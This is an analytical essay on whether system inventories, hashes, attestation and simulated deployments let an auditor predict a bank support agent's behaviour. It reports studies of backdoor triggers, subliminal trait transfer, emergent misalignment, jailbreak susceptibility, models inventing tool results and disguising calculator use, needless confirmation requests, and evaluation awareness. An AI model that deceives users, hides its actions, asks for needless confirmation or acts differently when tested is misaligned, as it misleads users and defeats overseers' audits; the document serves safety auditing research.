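On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. When engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. The company withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

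An inventory replica that Anthropic kept of its own systems would have helped with some of these faults much more than with others.

| Fault | What Anthropic's inventory would have shown |
|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Nothing wrong, because both kinds of server belonged in the list. Only a record of which server answered each request would have revealed the fault |
| Wrong setting on Google's chips | The changed setting, if a collector read it, but not the corrupted text |
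| Compiler flaw | A new code version, with no known vulnerability |
| Lower reasoning effort | The new value, on the first day |
| Repeated loss of reasoning | A new software version, but not the bug |
| Word limits in the system prompt | The added line or a new hash, but not the lower performance |

The inventory would have been clearest about the two changes that Anthropic made on purpose, though it would have shown only that something had changed. It might still have saved time. Anthropic had trouble connecting a jump in complaints on 29 August 2025 with that day's change in load balancing, and an engineer with a dated list of every change could have checked each one as a possible cause.

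The bank would have seen less, because a rented Sonnet 4 kept the same name throughout the 2025 faults. The 2026 changes did not affect customers who called the model directly, but they could have affected a support agent built with Anthropic's kit. In that case, the bank's SBOM should have listed the kit's version.

### What signatures, hashes and attestation prove

Signed records, hashed files and hardware that reports what it has loaded each prove something, but usually less than an auditor needs. Supporters of the inventory position can cite these measures to argue that the problems above come from unsecured records, and that the bank would not have to trust a name if the supplier used all three.

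A digital signature proves which company issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but a supplier can sign a false record. The signature would then make it harder for the supplier to deny responsibility for the error, which has some value in a dispute.

If the hash of the weights file on the server matches the one in the inventory, nobody has substituted or quantised the weights in that file. A particular answer may still not have come from that file, because the request may have gone to another server.

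Hardware attestation lets the bank check whether a running server loaded the files listed in the inventory. The server's processor holds a secret key that its manufacturer built in. When the server starts, the processor computes hashes of the software it loads into a protected area and signs them. The bank's software can check the signature and compare the hashes with the inventory before it sends a customer's message. If the signature also covers the key for the encrypted connection, the bank knows that the message went to this server and not to another server behind it.

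Attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded particular software, and particular weights if the signed statement includes them, but not that the software is correct. The 2025 compiler flaw would have passed every check because the servers were running the code that Anthropic meant to run. Attestation might have exposed the misrouted requests, but only if the signed statement had covered the context-window configuration and customers had checked each connection. Attestation also depends on the manufacturer keeping its keys safe.

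Several research systems apply these methods to AIBOMs. Erfan and colleagues list AIBoMGen, which generates signed records while a model is training, and AICert, which uses hardware to tie a model to its training configuration and data. Both cover how a model was trained. The bank also needs attestation from the servers that answer its customers, which it can get only if its supplier offers it.

A cryptographic proof of the computation would go further and show that a particular answer came from particular weights. Such proofs have required too much computation to be practical. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters, which is far smaller than a large language model. Mei and colleagues cite newer methods that let a cooperating supplier show that it ran the right model, even though the same computation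 gives slightly different numbers on different hardware.

### Settling the question for one deployment

An auditor can test the inventory of the parts that the bank controls by having deliberate changes made to them. With management's consent, an engineer adds a harmless full stop to the system prompt, replaces a certificate early and changes a setting in an unused tool. The auditor then checks which changes appear in the twin and how long they take to appear. This would measure how much the collectors miss and how fast the records go out of date.

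The auditor should also work back from real requests to the inventory records. If each log entry links to an inventory record, the auditor can compare that record with the prompt, settings and version that the software sent. If 300 randomly chosen requests all match their records, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all requests don't match.

The same method works for the supplier's servers if each answer comes with an attested identifier. In the worst hour of the 2025 routing fault, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, a sample of 20 requests would have had a 97% chance of including at least one that was misrouted. At the initial rate of 0.8%, the auditor would have needed about 370 requests for a 95% chance. Each request should come from a different conversation, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

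If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can already hash the weights as the server loads them, keep a reference copy on separate hardware, and compare the two copies' answers under identical settings. Because the bank knows its own sampling penalties and default prompts, differences caused by legitimate configuration are much less of a problem for it than for an outsider.

If the bank rents a closed model without attestation, nobody at the bank can confirm that the inventory matches the model that is running. The bank's contract can require the supplier to give notice of model changes, and a sudden shift in the answers to the bank's nightly test questions would be a good reason to question the supplier. Even if the answers never shift, the auditor should record the model's identity as the supplier's statement, not as a fact the bank has verified.

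## Does a complete record determine what the model does?

Suppose the bank solves these problems. Every field in the inventory is complete and correct, the collectors record each change within seconds, and the supplier's servers attest to what they have loaded. The auditor now knows what is running, but to judge from the record alone how the agent will treat customers, the auditor also needs some assurance that two systems with the same record will behave the same way.

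### Two agents with one record

Let R(s) be the record of a system s, and let B(s, x) be its behaviour on an input x, meaning the probabilities of its possible replies. An auditor who reads only the record applies some rule A to it and reaches the verdict A(R(s)). For any two systems s₁ and s₂:

if R(s₁) = R(s₂), then A(R(s₁)) = A(R(s₂))

The auditor therefore passes both systems or fails both. If, for some input x, B(s₁, x) meets a requirement and B(s₂, x) violates it, the verdict is wrong for one of them. A stricter rule or a more sophisticated program would not prevent this error, because it would receive the same record for both systems.

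A toy refund agent shows how such a pair can arise. For each request, it computes:

score = a × D + b × C

The agent computes the score aD + bC and pays if it is above 0.5. D is 1 if the account shows a duplicate payment and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the customer complains of one and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights a and b from 10,000 old cases. The customers in all of these cases happened to be honest, so D and C were always equal, and any a and b that add up to 1 fit every case.

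| | Weights | Honest customer, charged twice | Honest customer, charged once | Dishonest customer, charged once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a = 1, b = 0 | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Agent 2 | a = 0, b = 1 | Pays | Refuses | Pays |

Both agents could have the same record, which would say that the agent has two weights, was trained on 10,000 cases, and made no errors on another 1,000 cases from the same source. An auditor could not tell from that record which agent pays people who lie.

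This record describes the weights without identifying them, like the bank's record of a rented model whose hash is unknown. The argument applies to one requirement at a time, so it does not affect the £100 limit, for example, if the record includes the code that enforces it.

For a real model, the record is tiny compared with the weights. Koufos and colleagues' twin of a whole business network filled a few megabytes. A fairly small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. A 5 MB record has 40 million bits and the weights have 112 billion, so there are far more possible sets of weights than possible records, and many different sets of weights must have the same record.

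The number of those sets does not settle the question by itself, because nearly all of them would produce gibberish and many of the rest would behave almost identically. If training on the same data always led to similar behaviour, a description of the training might be good enough for an audit. Researchers have tested whether it does by training the same model several times.

### Training the same model again

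A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models repeatedly, changing little or nothing except the seed. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data, and they looked for differences between such models under harder conditions.

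In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On the usual test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the usual images hardly predicted which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

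Another experiment used BERT, an early language model. The researchers trained it from scratch five times and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models agreed about equally well with human judges, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how much more similar each model rated "a nurse is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and repeated the comparison for other jobs. The correlation between these differences and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models therefore relied on gender much more than others, although their records would differ only in the random seed.

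These models are old and small, but later studies have found the same pattern. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model with six seeds. The error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The seed that did best on the first test did worst on the second. A larger and more varied training set reduced the seed's effect on differences between groups of speakers but did not remove it.

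The study closest to the bank's case is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). It compared 150 language models, each with a billion weights and the same kind of safety training, by measuring how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful requests.

| What two models shared | Correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
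| The same pretraining run, with safety examples in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Knowing only what the pretraining data were would hardly help an auditor predict which requests would succeed. The data explained about half of the variation between models in how often they failed overall, though with a wide margin of error (12% to 70%). A record of the data therefore provides some evidence about a model's behaviour, but it is better evidence about the overall failure rate than about individual requests.

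Chang and colleagues' largest models are much smaller than those behind commercial support agents. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on models as large as the commercial ones, because it would mean paying for all of pretraining several times.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Supporters of the inventory can reply that a better description of the data would reveal more. Two discoveries from 2025 count against this reply. The first is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated it, and Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, reproduced it as follows:

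1. They told a model, the teacher, in its system prompt that it loved cats.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers.
3. They trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on 100,000 of these examples.
4. They asked the student which animal it loved.

The student named a cat in 42% of its answers, compared with 8% for the original model. An accurate description of its training data, "100,000 lists of two-digit numbers", would not have revealed this difference.

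A student model may acquire something cruder than a preference from its teacher. Students of a teacher that hated cats also named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers. Amjith and colleagues conclude that these students mainly acquired the concept of a cat. In an experiment with the colour crimson, however, the teacher's attitude made a large difference to the students' answers.

The main objection to reading much into this comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest with a medium number of additional weights and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model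 named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in only 12.9% without one.

Subliminal learning is fragile, so a bank has little reason to fear that an arbitrary list of numbers will change its agent. But LoRA is a common fine-tuning method, and the same-record argument requires only that some pairs of systems with the same record behave differently. Because the effect depends on the prompt, an auditor who tests the model without the bank's system prompt could miss most of it.

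*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass to a student through scores alone, without the student copying a teacher's text. The student trains on its own outputs, and a judge model with a hidden preference scores each one. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits pass most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model, but they can also pass between different models if the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

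Even an auditor with the entire dataset would have trouble finding the examples responsible for a behaviour. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to find them with methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to the behaviour. They used three models and three animals for each. When they ranked whole examples, their best method worked well for some of the nine combinations but did no better than chance for three. Ranking individual tokens worked better. Another technique located the responsible tokens more reliably, but it required comparison teachers with other preferences, which an auditor who does not know what trait to look for may not have.

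### Narrow training with broad effects

The other discovery is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure solutions to coding tasks, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known 20% rate of such answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

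Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated questions.

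A dataset description might read "6,000 questions and answers about car maintenance". A more honest description would add that the answers are wrong. An auditor who read that would rightly worry about the model's advice on brakes, but would have no reason to expect the model to suggest robbery. Wang and colleagues also found that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so even an auditor who read a sample of the data might not notice a problem.

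It is unclear how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code, using two seeds for each, and only two models became misaligned with both seeds. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four models it covers. The results may not conflict, because Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently only in models with more than 200 billion weights, and both open-weight models in the other study are that large.

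Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with the other. Each is nearly a real example of two systems with the same record, though part of the difference may be noise. The length of training also mattered. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 steps with no detectable misalignment, but it became misaligned later. An inventory could easily include the number of steps, but an auditor could not tell from that number that 40 steps were too many.

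A bank that fine-tunes an agent on its own staff's chats probably faces a smaller risk. When people had written the fine-tuning data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### What a hash carries over

The best reply to the same-record argument is to add a hash of the weights to the record, which would give Agent 1 and Agent 2 different records. If the AI company or an independent laboratory has tested a model with the same hash, the bank's auditor can use the results without repeating the tests.

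A model's behaviour depends on its weights, input, settings and serving software. If all of these are the same, results from the laboratory's copy also apply to the bank's. The auditor must check more than the hash of the weights, because the same weights can behave very differently with another system prompt, as Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment shows.

The results also cover only what somebody tested. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different messages of 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of the sensible ones, so auditors have to generalise from a sample. A hash ensures that the sample came from the right model but does not make the sample more representative.

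In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they asked the model trained on that 90% mixture the same questions but told it to format its answers as Python strings, 25% of its answers were misaligned. An inventory listing this model's hash and standard test results would have been correct but would not have revealed this misalignment.

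A hash also cannot show how large a change is, because altering one weight changes the hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole model. After an update, the auditor cannot tell from the hash whether the agent's behaviour has changed slightly or completely.

### Rebuilding a model from its training record

Another reply is that a record could contain everything used in training: the data and their order, the code, the seed and the starting weights. Training is a computation, so in principle anyone could repeat it and get the same weights. The record would then determine the model's behaviour even without a hash.

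Chang and colleagues tried something close to this by repeating one of their pretraining runs twice with the original code, data, seed and starting weights. The failures of models from a single run have a correlation of 0.984. If the record had reproduced the model, the copies' failures should have matched the original's about as closely, but the average correlation was 0.844, not far above the 0.811 for runs with different seeds. Even the two repeats, which ran on the same type of hardware as each other, had a correlation of only 0.851.

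The likely cause is rounding. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most models, split a sum among many small units, and the order in which the parts are added can vary, which changes how the result is rounded. Each difference is tiny, but the differences can build up over many thousands of training steps, because each step starts from the result of the last. Engineers can make the GPUs use a fixed order, though this usually slows training. They must do so during the original training, because an order that was neither fixed nor written down can't be recovered from the record later.

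Repeating the training also takes a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each training run of a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 hours of processor time, and commercial models are often far larger. The bank's supplier would also have to hand over its training data and code, which it probably regards as its most valuable secrets.

The inventory position would fail even if an auditor could use the training record to repeat the training perfectly. The auditor would get a set of weights, and would still have to run the model to find out how it treats customers. The record would explain how to build a running replica but would not replace it.

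### Inspecting the weights

An auditor who has the weights can also examine the model's internals. Interpretability researchers try to infer what a model has learned by examining its weights and internal activity, and their methods can already find some things that ordinary tests miss.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. One was typically active in text about toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity distinguished all the misaligned models they studied from the aligned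 ones, and sometimes rose before their behavioural tests detected a problem.

Amjith and colleagues' "weight lens" takes the change in the weights during fine-tuning and calculates which words that change promotes, without looking at any activity. It identified the hidden trait of nearly every student, including some that another test of the students' behaviour did not reveal. If the bank fine-tuned an open-weight model, its auditors could use a method like this to check for unexpected traits with little effort.

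Both methods require a "before" model for comparison, which the bank would not have for a model it rents. The researchers also knew there was something to find, and it was usually a single concept such as "cat" or "toxic character". Improper refunds might instead result from a mixture of politeness, trust in customers and a misreading of the bank's rules, all of which are useful or harmless in other chats.

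A negative result is especially hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues measured activity on 44 prompts, so little or no activity in a feature is evidence about those prompts and similar ones. In 2026, an auditor can use interpretability to find good reasons to suspect a model and ideas for further tests, but cannot use it to certify that a large model has no undiscovered harmful behaviour.

Formal verification aims at that kind of certainty by using mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined set. For example, it can prove for small neural networks that slightly brightening a particular image will never change its classification. The bank could also use it on its ordinary code to prove that no refund above £100 reaches the payments system without an approval, whatever text the model produces.

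The method is much less useful for the model itself. The calculations become very hard for networks with billions of weights, and the auditor would first have to define the property exactly. "The refund is at most £100" is easy to write in mathematical form, but "The agent never misleads a customer about their rights" is hard to formalise because whether a reply misleads depends on what the customer already believes and how they will read it. No method seems able to prove such a statement about a large language model for all possible conversations.

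### Different answers from the same weights

A model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same input, even without random sampling. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should produce the same reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services often return different replies anyway.

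Rounding is again part of the explanation, because it can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds 1.00 and 0.004 first, it rounds the result to 1.00, and adding the other 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A language model performs billions of such additions for each token, and their order can depend on the type and number of processors.

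Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how hardware and batch size (the number of requests processed together) change a model's output at temperature 0. They ran four models in 12 configurations each, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The least stable model had 7 billion weights and reasoned at length before answering. Its accuracy on a 2024 maths competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations, and its answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both figures fell to zero with 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

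The 9 points are an extreme case, since the competition has only 30 questions and each is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. A similar model without long reasoning varied by 1.7 points on the competition and by 0.8 on the larger set. Average performance is therefore fairly stable if the test is large enough, but individual answers are not. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under the first configuration, but under the second "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the replies diverged from that word on.

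The bank could record its hardware, but it would also need to know how busy the supplier was. In a passage Willison quotes, Thinking Machines Lab argues that changing load is the main cause of variation in commercial services. The serving software groups requests from different customers into batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums. The reply to a bank customer could therefore depend on how many other customers sent requests at the same moment. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that fixing the seed does not help, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens.

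Engineers can prevent this variation with software that keeps the order of the sums the same for every batch size. According to *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the lab's work, the lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 distinct replies. With the software, all 1,000 replies were identical. Differences between types of GPU require another fix. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the leading method slows models down and proposes a faster one.

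For most audit questions, this variation is a minor problem because the auditor can repeat each test and treat behaviour as a set of probabilities, as in the definition of B(s, x). It matters more after an incident. If the agent promised a customer £90 on 12 March, engineers may be unable to reproduce the promise even with the right weights, prompt and settings, and their failure would not show that the log is wrong.

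### Properties that a record leaves open

An auditor with a complete record, a matching hash and a good set of test results would still not know how the agent responds to unfamiliar inputs, how well it resists attack, whether it makes more errors with some groups of customers, whether its stated confidence is reliable, or whether it has hidden triggers. Finding out any of these requires testing a running model, and the results may no longer hold after an update.

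For example, Chang and colleagues identified the most effective type of attack on each of their models. The same type remained the most effective in 67% of comparisons after they reordered the safety examples, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data. If the bank's supplier trains its next model from scratch, a list of attacks that worked on the old model is a useful starting point but a poor guide to which will work best on the new one.

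Ginjala and colleagues compared their speech models' error rates across speakers of different ethnicities. The error rate was highest for Black speakers, and it varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds. The usual margin of error, which allows only for the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. A supplier could publish accurate group results for one version, then release another that was trained on the same data and has the same overall score but is noticeably less fair. The bank would need to check whether its agent wrongly refuses refunds more often to customers who write in imperfect English, and repeat the check after each update.

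A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. D'Amour and colleagues compared two models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina and differed only in their random seed. The models' calibration was nearly identical for the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different for a fifth. If the bank's agent passes a case to an employee whenever its confidence is below 80%, the same threshold could send staff too few cases after an update or a change in what customers ask about.

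Hidden triggers are the hardest to test for, because the model behaves well until the right words appear. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. None of the model's answers were misaligned when they told it they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. They knew to try fish because they had written the recipes. Someone who plants a trigger can choose one that is much harder to guess, and cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect. A monthly refund limit in the bank's code would still stop a customer who knew the trigger from taking more than £100 without approval.

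## Does behaviour in a running replica predict behaviour in production?

Test results from a replica are useful to an auditor only if the agent behaves in much the same way with real customers. Nubank compared simulated and real failure rates for four versions of one agent, which is too few to establish whether one predicts the other. OpenAI has run a much larger comparison, using its own users' conversations.

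### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that needs no simulated customers. A company that is about to replace one model with another already has conversations between real users and the old model, and it can use them to forecast how the new one will behave:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent traffic. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
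2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. For each known kind, a language model grades the replies according to fixed instructions. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

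At the bank, a prefix might contain the complaint about the petrol station, the agent's question about which card the customer used, and the customer's answer. The new model would reply to that answer. This is much like shadow running on stored conversations and has the same weakness in longer exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That result may not hold for a fraudster who needs five messages to persuade the agent.

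The study covers about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, held with the reasoning versions of four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as harassment, and dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. They left out business customers, conversations with attachments, and traffic from companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. The bank's agent would belong to that last group, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

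### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One is OpenAI's older test, Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other is to assume that every rate will be the same as it was for the previous model.

The older test covers only nine categories of forbidden content. Over three changes of model, the real rate in one of these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the older test in seven (54%). In three of its six misses, the older test had found no violations by either model, so it predicted no change.

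An auditor cannot know before a release which rates will change this much. Over all 27 comparable cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the older test in 16, a smaller gap than in the headline figures.

The forecast rates were usually close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91.

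That correlation is weaker evidence of predictive accuracy than it looks, because the categories vary widely in how common they are. Any forecaster who knows that invented facts are far more common than extremist propaganda will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

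| Category (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

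The method did best in the first three rows. False statements about tools more than tripled with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. In the last three rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the simulation.

Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming no change. To score a forecast rate p after K of N real replies turned out bad, Williams and colleagues used:

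loss = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had the lower (better) loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss, which depends heavily on the most common categories, was slightly higher than the other method's (p = 0.66 in a test of whether the simulation was better). Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have done better than the other method, so the result is weak evidence that the two are equally good. Among the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight.

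The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. Those forecasts did not beat either simpler method by a statistically significant margin. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The new forecasts at first clearly beat the older test. After seeing the results, the researchers found a mistake in their calculation for the older test, and correcting it narrowed the advantage (p = 0.047). They disclose all this and no longer describe the comparison as confirmatory.

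### Replica error and changed use

A forecast can fail because the replica differs from production or because users bring the new model different conversations. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes after the release by replaying GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own live traffic. With the same model and the same users, any remaining difference from the real rate must come from the replica, apart from chance. The full error is then a product of two factors:

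real rate / forecast = (real rate / replayed rate) × (replayed rate / forecast)

The first factor measures the mismatch between replica and production, and the second measures the effect of changed conversations. They can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replica and production. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Many people would have expected changes in user behaviour to matter more, since users change their habits when a new model appears and engineers cannot prevent that.

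The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the step to the user as a search. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high. Changes in the conversations can account for a factor of at most about 2.5, so the replica must account for a factor of at least eight. The forecast also got the direction of change wrong. It was well below GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0, which implied an improvement, but GPT-5.4's real rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's.

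The same model, given the same conversations, therefore misbehaved at very different rates depending on the software around it. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the mismatch came from generating replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves users. They have since fixed this. OpenAI treats the finding as good news, because engineers can improve a replica more easily than they can predict users. It is only partly good news for the bank's auditor, because a replica can look complete and still get the rate of one kind of failure wrong by a factor of eight, and nobody will know which kind until someone compares the replica with live data. Even a well-built replica will miss temporary serving faults like Anthropic's in 2025.

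Changes in use may matter more at the bank than they did at OpenAI. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed system prompts during those weeks. The researchers now think prefixes should come from the most recent traffic. They also warn that their results provide little evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. If the bank gave its agent a new tool for raising credit limits, last month's conversations would contain almost no requests to use it.

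### Making simulated tools more realistic

The main study covered chat, but the bank's agent uses tools, and their results depend on things outside the conversation. For example, a payments search returns whatever is in the database at that moment. A new model may also make a request that the old one never made, so there is no stored result for it.

Williams and colleagues studied this problem with about 120,000 recorded tasks in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The agent in the recordings ran on GPT-5.4. The researchers replayed the final stage of each task with GPT-5.5, and another language model wrote the tools' replies. They gave this simulator four kinds of added context:

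| Added context | What it supplies | What the bank could use |
|---|---|---|
| The original conversation | The real reply to an identical request, a basis for guessing the reply to a similar one, and any failures that occurred | The search results from the customer's real chat |
| The code as it was at the time | Real results from commands that need no outside connection | A copy of the code that calculates monthly refund totals |
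| A database of past tool requests and replies | Examples of the usual format and content | Past replies from the refund tool, including refusals |
| Read-only access to network services | Current facts that the simulator can look up but not change | A read-only connection to card payments |

In the realism test, GPT-5.4 saw a real ending and a simulated ending of the same task, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the added context and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of added context. Guessing would give 50%. Each kind helped on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up.

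This is a much better result than Nubank's, where experts could usually spot the simulation. But GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have missed its own habits, and a stronger model might do better than chance at spotting the simulation. The original conversation is also less helpful when the new model takes very different steps from the old one, which is when an auditor most needs a reliable answer.

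Realistic tools would not guarantee accurate rates of misbehaviour, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own recorded tasks. The replayed rates were close to the real ones, "just about, within error bars" according to OpenAI. That is encouraging for agents, but some of the bank's customers will try to cheat its support agent, which programmers at an AI company rarely do with their coding tool.

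### What outside auditors can do with public data

OpenAI's conversations are private, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could get useful forecasts without them. They replaced the private prefixes with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

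Forecasts made with WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those made with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were still informative, correctly identifying which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders also lack the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. The graders had used this text to detect dishonesty, for example when the reasoning showed that a "fact" in the answer was false. Without it, the average error for such categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

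An outside auditor could therefore use public data to rank models or to notice that a company's published rates are implausible. But with forecasts off by a factor of two or three in either direction, the auditor could not certify that a rate is below a legal limit unless the forecast is far below that limit. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', because it consists of ChatGPT conversations.

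Having its own logs gives the bank one advantage over these outsiders. It needs only an endpoint for the new model to replay them, not the weights. An external auditor could choose the prefixes and grading instructions and, as with sampled logs, would not need to take the conversations away from the bank.

### Evaluation awareness

Even a replica with accurate data may wrongly predict behaviour in production if the model recognises that it is being tested. A model with this ability, known as evaluation awareness, might follow the rules more carefully in a test than it does with customers.

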